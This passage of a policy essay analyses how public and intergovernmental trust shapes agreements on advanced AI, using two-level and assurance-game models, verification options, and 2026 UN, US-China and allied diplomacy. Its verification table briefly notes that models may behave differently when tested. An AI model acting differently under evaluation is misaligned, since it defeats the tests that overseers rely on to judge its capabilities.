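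The claim about low trust and strong capacity also needs testing. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT was unusually quick and visible. Two years later, Italians still had little trust in their country to regulate AI, though they might have had even less without the order. Ortiz Quintairos Jorge argues that regulation raises political trust only if it works for a long time and people extend their good opinion of it to government in general.

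The Dutch and Australian cases don't fit neatly into any of the four combinations. Both agencies were powerful in the usual sense, since one could reclaim a family's entire benefit and the other could send out hundreds of thousands of debt notices, but they lacked the ability to notice their own mistakes and stop. An AI regulator could have the same problem even if it had plenty of engineers, so a measure of its capacity should include whether an outsider can force it to correct a decision.

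## Trust between countries and agreements on advanced AI

A national AI law offers little protection against models that companies train elsewhere. If a foreign developer releases a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers, a strict regulator at home can't do much about it. Governments could agree to limit advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them), but each would have to trust the others to keep the agreement, and each might need its own legislature's approval. In theory, distrust can prevent a deal that every government wants. In 2026, however, the main governments also seemed to want different things, and more trust would not have changed that.

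### Who has to trust whom

For an agreement on advanced AI to work, people need some trust in their own negotiators, or they will suspect the negotiators of giving too much away. They also need some trust in foreign regulators, who will have to hold foreign companies to the agreement. And governments need to trust each other to comply.

Polls measure only public opinion. Governments may trust each other more or less than their voters do, because they can rely on intelligence reports and years of private meetings. In the 2026 Brookings podcast *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman draws on seven years of unofficial talks about AI and national security to discuss US-China dialogue. The podcast describes AI-enabled cyber and biological risks as shared concerns. Experts who have met for that long may know which promises the other side is likely to keep, but their knowledge won't help if legislators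 at home reject the agreement.

### What a legislature will approve

In a 1988 article, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, but each also has to win approval at home. Putnam called the agreements a country would approve its "win-set". A deal is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

Suppose two countries, Northland and Southland, negotiate how many times a year each may inspect the other's AI data centres. Northland's parliament wants at least 4 inspections because it isn't sure Southland's regulator will do its job. It won't accept more than 12 because foreign inspectors might steal secrets. Southland's parliament would accept 2 to 9.

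| | Northland accepts | Southland accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 to 12 | 2 to 9 | 4 to 9 |
| Northlanders lose trust in Southland's regulator | 8 to 12 | 2 to 9 | 8 or 9 |
| Southlanders also lose trust in their own negotiators | 8 to 12 | 2 to 6 | None |

In the last row, Southlanders suspect that their negotiators have been careless with secrets, so their parliament allows fewer inspections. That makes the deal impossible, although the two governments trust each other as much as they did at the start.

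The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar disagreement in 1963 while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviets offered three. They agreed instead to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without entering the other's territory, and both continued testing underground.

A distrustful legislature can also strengthen its country's negotiating position. Northland's negotiators can truthfully say that parliament will reject any agreement with fewer than 8 inspections, which may push Southland to accept more than it wanted. Low public trust might therefore lead to fewer but stricter agreements.

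Distrust could block a treaty in the United States at many points, since ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote. Presidents can make less formal agreements without the Senate, but their successors can easily drop them. In a 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Those respondents would not necessarily oppose a treaty, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. In China, the people who can block an agreement are mostly in the Communist Party leadership, so polls of the public would be less useful for judging what the country could ratify.

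### How people rate foreign regulators

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports the 2025 results for 25 countries. The table compares them with 2026 results for seven middle-income countries from The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

| Median share who trust each to regulate AI | EU | United States | China |
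|---|---|---|---|
| 25 countries, 2025 | 53% | 37% | 27% |
| Seven middle-income countries, 2026 | 34% | 35% | 43% |

The two rows cover different countries, so they don't show that China overtook the others within a year. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), Pew's report, covers a survey of 37 countries, but Pew asked about trust in foreign regulators in only some of them. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), an article from China's state broadcaster CGTN, puts that number at 12 countries and regions. The 43% median describes only the seven middle-income ones. People trusted China most in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, none of which was in the 2025 poll.

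Pew Research Center's earlier poll, in 2025, included many wealthy countries where people distrust China, such as Japan, where only 7% trusted it to regulate AI. But more people trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, so China would also have looked popular in that poll if it had covered only those four countries.

Some of the difference may still be a real change. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Miner, 2026) reports that opinions of China have recently improved while opinions of the United States have worsened. The News International reports that Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, told Euronews Next that warmer feelings towards China in middle-income countries probably affected the answers about AI. Other polls are less favourable to China. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes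 a survey of 18,000 people in 15 countries. Most thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust. *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that trust in both countries' leadership is falling.

The EU's 2025 score also slightly overstates trust in the EU as a foreign regulator, because nine of the 25 countries are EU members. The median among non-members was 48%, still well above the American and Chinese scores.

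These answers probably reflect people's feelings towards a country more than the quality of its regulators, since few respondents are likely to have compared countries' AI policies. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States to do so, compared with 15% on the left.

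Even if the answers reflect general feelings, they could still affect ratification, but only in countries whose legislatures vote on the agreement. Pakistanis' trust in China won't affect a vote in the US Senate, but Americans' views could. Only 13% of Americans trust China to regulate AI, and 76% don't.

Such distrust makes an agreement harder but not impossible. Few Americans trusted the Soviet government in 1988, yet the Senate approved a treaty with it on nuclear missiles by 93 votes to 5. The treaty allowed each side to inspect the other's missile sites, an approach President Ronald Reagan often described with a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". People may even be keener on a treaty with a country they distrust, because they see more need for one.

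### When both governments would rather hold back

Even governments that could ratify an agreement may not trust each other enough to sign it. Political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) using an assurance game, in which each side would rather cooperate than take advantage of the other, but does worst if only it cooperates.

This example uses invented numbers. Each of two governments can hold back, by keeping to an agreed limit on AI development, or race to build more capable models. The table shows how good each result is for one of them.

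| | The other government holds back | The other government races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Joint restraint is best for both. Racing while the other holds back brings an advantage but also the dangers of rushing, so it is worth only 3. If *p* is the chance that the other government will comply, the average results are:

Hold back: 4*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*

Race: 3*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

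Holding back is at least as good as racing only if 4*p* is at least *p* + 2, so *p* must be at least two-thirds. A government that is 60% sure the other will hold back will race, because racing is worth 2.6 on average and holding back 2.4. If the other government reasons the same way, both race and get 2, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both held back.

Verification can help by giving early warning. A government that quickly discovers cheating can resume its own development before it falls far behind, so holding back alone might be worth 1 instead of 0. The average result of holding back becomes 3*p* + 1, and it pays if *p* is at least one-half. Verification can also have other effects:

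| Situation | Lowest chance of compliance at which holding back pays |
|---|---|
| No verification | 67% |
| Early warning raises the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Early warning, and the other side's quick response cuts the value of cheating from 3 to 2 | 33% |
| Early warning, but inspections expose secrets and cut the value of joint restraint from 4 to 3.5 | 67% |

In the last row, the harm from exposing secrets fully offsets the benefit of early warning, so a government might refuse inspections even if it intended to comply.

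Domestic trust affects this calculation too, because a sincere government may be unable to keep its promise. Its legislature might refuse to ratify the agreement, or its successor might abandon it. Putnam called this "involuntary defection". Suppose a government is 90% sure that its rival is sincere but only 70% sure that a sincere rival could deliver. The chance of compliance is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, which is too low without verification but high enough with early warning. A government whose own voters distrust it may find it harder to make foreign governments believe its promises.

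Kydd argues that governments can build trust by making gestures that a government planning to cheat would be unwilling to make. In December 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A government that wanted to attack Western Europe would have been very unlikely to do that. A comparable gesture for AI might be to pause a large training project or let foreign inspectors into a data centre before other countries do so. A speech in favour of safe AI is much weaker evidence of a government's intentions, since a government that planned to race could give the same speech.

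### What inspectors could check

Advanced AI currently depends on large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make. These chips fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, so they are easier to monitor than the software.

| What to check | Possible methods | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips a country has | Sales records, counts on site | Smuggling and unreported production |
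| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use | Ordinary data centres look similar, and several smaller sites can share the work |
| What the chips are doing | Usage records, monitoring devices built into the hardware | The same chips train new models and run finished ones, and records can reveal secrets |
| What finished models can do | Tests by outside evaluators | Tests can miss abilities, and models may behave differently when tested |
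| Whether something has gone wrong | Incident reports, whistleblowers | Governments and companies can stay silent |

Estimates of China's AI computing power differ widely, which shows how much work inspectors would have. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel that attributes about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and about 15% to China, or a fifth of the American share. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) puts China's computing power at 1% to 4% of American capacity. The lower estimate may count only computing power that China can produce without foreign chips. Governments would have to agree on what to count before they could agree on a limit.

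Any limit would also go out of date quickly. The UN panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can do doubles roughly every four to seven months. If inspectors came once a year, that length would grow by a factor of 3.3 to 8 between visits. Better training methods also let developers achieve more with the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing power would allow more capable systems every year.

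Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing. A trained AI model is a file, so someone can copy it to another country while leaving the original intact. Verification would therefore work better for preventing the training of a dangerous model than for controlling one that already exists.

Testing finished models would require evaluators whom both sides accepted. The American and Chinese governments might each not believe results from the other country's laboratories, so they would probably have to run the tests together or find evaluators from other countries. Tanner and colleagues report that officials and experts who met in July 2026 generally agreed that the world needs more independent evaluators and better data on how people use AI, but expected the data to be hard to collect.

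### Distrust or conflicting interests

An assurance game assumes that both sides want joint restraint. If one would rather win the race, trust can't solve the problem. Suppose racing while the other holds back is worth 5 instead of 3:

Hold back: 4*p*

Race: 5*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2

Racing is now better for every value of *p*, even if the other government is certain to comply. More trust would only make the other side easier to exploit. Early warning that raises the value of holding back alone to 1 doesn't help either. The average result of holding back is then 3*p* + 1, which is always one point less than racing. Verification could still work if the other side responded so quickly that cheating brought no advantage, but then the threat of a response would replace trust.

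Governments can also want joint restraint but disagree about its terms. A freeze on computing power at current levels would preserve the American lead over China, while an equal limit for both countries would remove it. Each government could fully trust the other's promises and still reject its proposal. Uncertainty about who is ahead makes agreement harder. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 33% of Americans weren't sure whether China or the United States was more advanced.

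The two explanations predict different behaviour. A government held back by distrust should argue mostly about inspections and penalties, and should become more willing to sign as these improve. A government with conflicting interests should keep refusing even when offered good verification, or argue mostly about where to set the limits. However, a government that wants to win may claim to distrust its rival because that sounds more acceptable.

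### The diplomacy of 2026

#### The UN meeting in Geneva

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust", quoted in Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

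The Dialogue was not meant to produce binding limits, so their absence is poor evidence of distrust. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes it as a place for sharing good practices and national experiences and building common approaches.

The more than 1,500 written submissions received before the meeting showed different priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries obtain the computing power, skills and institutions to develop and govern AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. At the meeting, the American representative emphasised the use of AI and economic growth, while the EU representative warned against a race to the bottom.

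Many governments have good reason to care more about getting access to advanced AI than about restraining it. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are mainly in the United States and China. A country without large data centres isn't competing to build advanced AI, but it could lose if an agreement kept the technology in the hands of those who already have it. Better verification wouldn't remove that concern, though promising these countries access might.

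The UN's 40-member scientific panel might make governments trust each other slightly more by giving them a shared set of facts. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel has three years to work, but the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

#### China's bid for leadership

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) announced the founding agreement, which 29 countries signed, in July 2026. The organisation will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. *Who should regulate global AI?* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes China's efforts as a bid for global leadership in regulating AI.

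Public trust in China could make it easier for governments in some middle-income countries to join the organisation. These governments also have practical reasons to join, since China presents it as a way to cooperate on innovation. Mills reports that Beijing's appeal to developing countries rests on flexibility and non-interference. Non-interference may attract members, but it would be hard to combine with inspections of their data centres.

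The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands were among ten new partners that joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Yet in the 2025 poll, people in most of the European countries surveyed broadly distrusted the United States to regulate AI. Public distrust evidently doesn't stop governments from joining a group that offers them something they want. But the group's declaration isn't binding and concerns supplies, so joining required much less trust than a limit on AI development would.

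#### Talks between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Mills reports that they agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a system for notifying each other of incidents. An American official compared this system to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments".

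Distrust could explain why the United States and China agreed on so little. Trump has often argued that safety rules would help China win. In an assurance game, where each country is willing to hold back only if it expects the other to, that argument makes sense if Trump expects China to race whatever the United States does. Very few Americans trust China to regulate AI, so a president would also have trouble defending an agreement without strong verification.

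Conflicting interests explain the result at least as well as distrust does. Trump wanted to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", which suggests opposition to any new limits. Some Republicans and technology executives also fear that regulation would make American companies less competitive. The United States restricts chip exports to keep China behind, while China wants better access to those chips. Neither aim depends on whether the other side keeps its promises. Xi said that AI should always remain "under human control", but by Kydd's standard this is weak evidence of trustworthiness because an untrustworthy state could easily say the same. China's domestic rules also focus on content and data rather than on international limits to development.

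Nobody can yet say how much of the deadlock is due to distrust and how much to each side's desire to win. One test would be to offer both governments an agreement with strong verification and see whether either still refused. An incident-notification system would be worth having in either case, because even rivals that both want to win have reason to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. It wouldn't verify anything, though, since each side would choose what to report.

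#### The EU, Canada and the United Kingdom

The EU, Canada and the United Kingdom face fewer obstacles of this kind when they cooperate. In September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen supported slowing AI development and promised to work with Canada, the UK and other allies on AI safety, according to The News International. All three had already signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which lets each party choose how to address risks from private companies.

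Public trust in AI regulation is fairly high in Canada and Britain. In the 2025 poll, most Canadians trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, as did 67% of British people with education beyond secondary school and 49% of those without. Poushter and colleagues found that most Canadians and Britons also trusted their own countries to do so, so their negotiators would start with some goodwill.

But the leading AI developers are in the United States and China. If the EU, Canada and the UK limited their own companies while those two kept racing, they would be in the same position as a government that holds back alone. They might do better to share incident reports, test models together and set common conditions for selling AI in their markets. The EU can already restrict foreign models that break its rules, and companies would find it harder to ignore conditions that all three imposed. This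 would give them some influence over American and Chinese developers without an agreement between Washington and Beijing, but only over models the developers want to sell in those markets.
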